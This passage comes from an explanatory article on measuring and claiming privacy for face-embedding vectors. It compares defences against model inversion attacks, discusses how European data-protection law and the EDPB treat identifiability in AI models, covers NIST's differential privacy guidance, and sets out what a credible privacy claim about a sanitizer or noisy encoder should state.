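|---|---|---|---|
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% | 6.59 times |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% | 3.04 times |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% | 2.18 times |
| No defence | 82.3% | 96.9% | 1.18 times |
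| BiDO | 75.4% | 87.6% | 1.16 times |
| AT-AT | 5.8% | 5.8% | None |

NegLS came fifth of eight practical defences against the strongest attack, though it had looked the best before. It suppresses the gradients that the standard attack follows, so the attack stalled even though the classifier still contained the information. AT-AT was the only model on this dataset whose measured leakage didn't rise, but it isn't practical because it is designed to make the classifier easy to fool with tiny changes to an image.

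The results also depend on which network judges the reconstructions. For one classifier, the usual judging network recognized 43% of the reconstructed faces, while a network trained to resist tiny changes to images recognized 90% of them. For the undefended classifier, the usual network recognized 82% and the other 46%.

These attacks reveal people in the training data, not new users. But a sanitizer for released vectors, like NegLS, can pass a test because the attacker's training got stuck.

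### Which test do regulators use?

Of the three measures, the attacker test is closest to the standard in European law, although the law covers a wider range of attackers than anyone can test. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about an identified or identifiable person. Its Recital 26 says that deciding whether someone is identifiable means considering "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the company or anyone else, given the cost, time and technology available. One failed attack is therefore not enough to show that a person can't be identified, but the law doesn't require protection against the best possible attacker. The answer can change over time, because attacks become more likely to be used as they get cheaper.

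The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, applied this test to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. EDPB (2024) explains that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, because the data can remain "absorbed" in its weights. According to IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, a company must show with evidence that the likelihood of extracting people's training data is "insignificant". Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's guidance on AI models and data protection* lists membership inference and inversion among the attacks to consider, and says regulators should assess models case by case. A small proved ε would be strong evidence here because it limits every such attack on a training record, but one failed inversion attack would be weak evidence, given how much Smith and colleagues gained by changing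 the settings.

The EDPB's opinion concerns people in the training data. But when a new user of the smile app sends a vector, the company knows whose phone sent it, so the vector is personal data however well it hides ethnicity. The GDPR has stricter rules for data that reveal ethnic origin or health, but the EDPB didn't analyze them. It only cited a court ruling that these rules can apply to a whole set of data if one item is sensitive and nobody can separate the items at collection. A face vector that carries ethnicity may be such a set, but the opinion doesn't settle this.

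If the company passes the vectors to someone else, whether they are personal data may depend on whether the recipient can identify the people. In *EDPS v SRB*, an EU banking agency had sent the audit firm Deloitte comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors, without their names. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) held that such pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone, because a recipient may be unable to identify the people. But the agency's duty to tell people who would receive their data depended on whether the agency itself could identify them when it collected the comments. The court sent the case back to the lower court. It was interpreting a regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR defines personal data in the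 same way.

By this reasoning, the smile app's company might have to tell users about an outside analyst even if the analyst couldn't identify anyone. With ordinary face embeddings, the analyst could probably identify some users by running photographs of named people through the encoder and looking for close matches.

The law may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and several other laws to reduce companies' costs (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The Commission's version would make the definition of personal data depend on what each organization holding the data can reasonably do to identify someone. On October 21, 2026, the governments of the member states agreed on a negotiating position (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). That position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation,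 according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* from the campaign website GDPR-OMNIBUS. The existing definition applies until the institutions agree on a new text.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published non-binding guidance on DP as Special Publication 800-226, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). NIST completed it in March 2025 after a 2023 draft. NIST gives the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in a database. The guidelines set out what to consider when judging such a promise. They also describe "privacy hazards", the common mistakes people make when they put the mathematics into practice.

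### What a credible claim contains

The European test is about identifying people, so a company that already knows its users needs another way to state what a vector reveals about them. "Our vectors are anonymous" and "we train with differential privacy" both leave out what the vector hides and from whom. The table shows two imaginary claims for the smile app that include these details, one for an encoder that adds Gaussian noise with σ = 2 and one for a learned sanitizer.

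| | Encoder that adds noise | Learned sanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Any yes-or-no fact about the photograph | Ethnicity, as labelled in the test data |
| Attacker's knowledge | Anything except the phone's random numbers | The encoder, its training method and 50,000 labelled photographs |
| Attacker's methods | All | Twelve kinds of classifier, some designed for this sanitizer |
| Data distribution | Any | 10,000 people who resemble the app's users |
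| Balanced accuracy | At most 69% from one vector and 94% from ten | 55% from one vector |
| Most exposed people | The limit holds for every pair of photographs | At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the attacker identifies 10% of people with S = 1 |
| Kind of number | Proved limit | Best attack as of December 2026 |

If the two groups are equally common, 99% of the people the attacker flags at the low false-alarm rate have S = 1. One in ten people with S = 1 therefore has almost no protection. This doesn't show in the sanitizer's average of 55%, which is close to guessing.

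To find these people, a tester can look at the attacker's most confident guesses and report the results separately by sex, age group and ethnic group. The tester can also follow Aerni and colleagues and look for the photographs a sanitizer is likely to handle worst, such as those with unusual lighting or faces unlike any in its training data. The tester should train the attackers on sanitized vectors and state in the claim how many attacks were tried.

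An encoder that adds noise also needs an audit, because the 69% limit applies to the mathematical design, and a single error in the phone's software could invalidate the limit for every user. The company should publish the code so that outsiders can check it.
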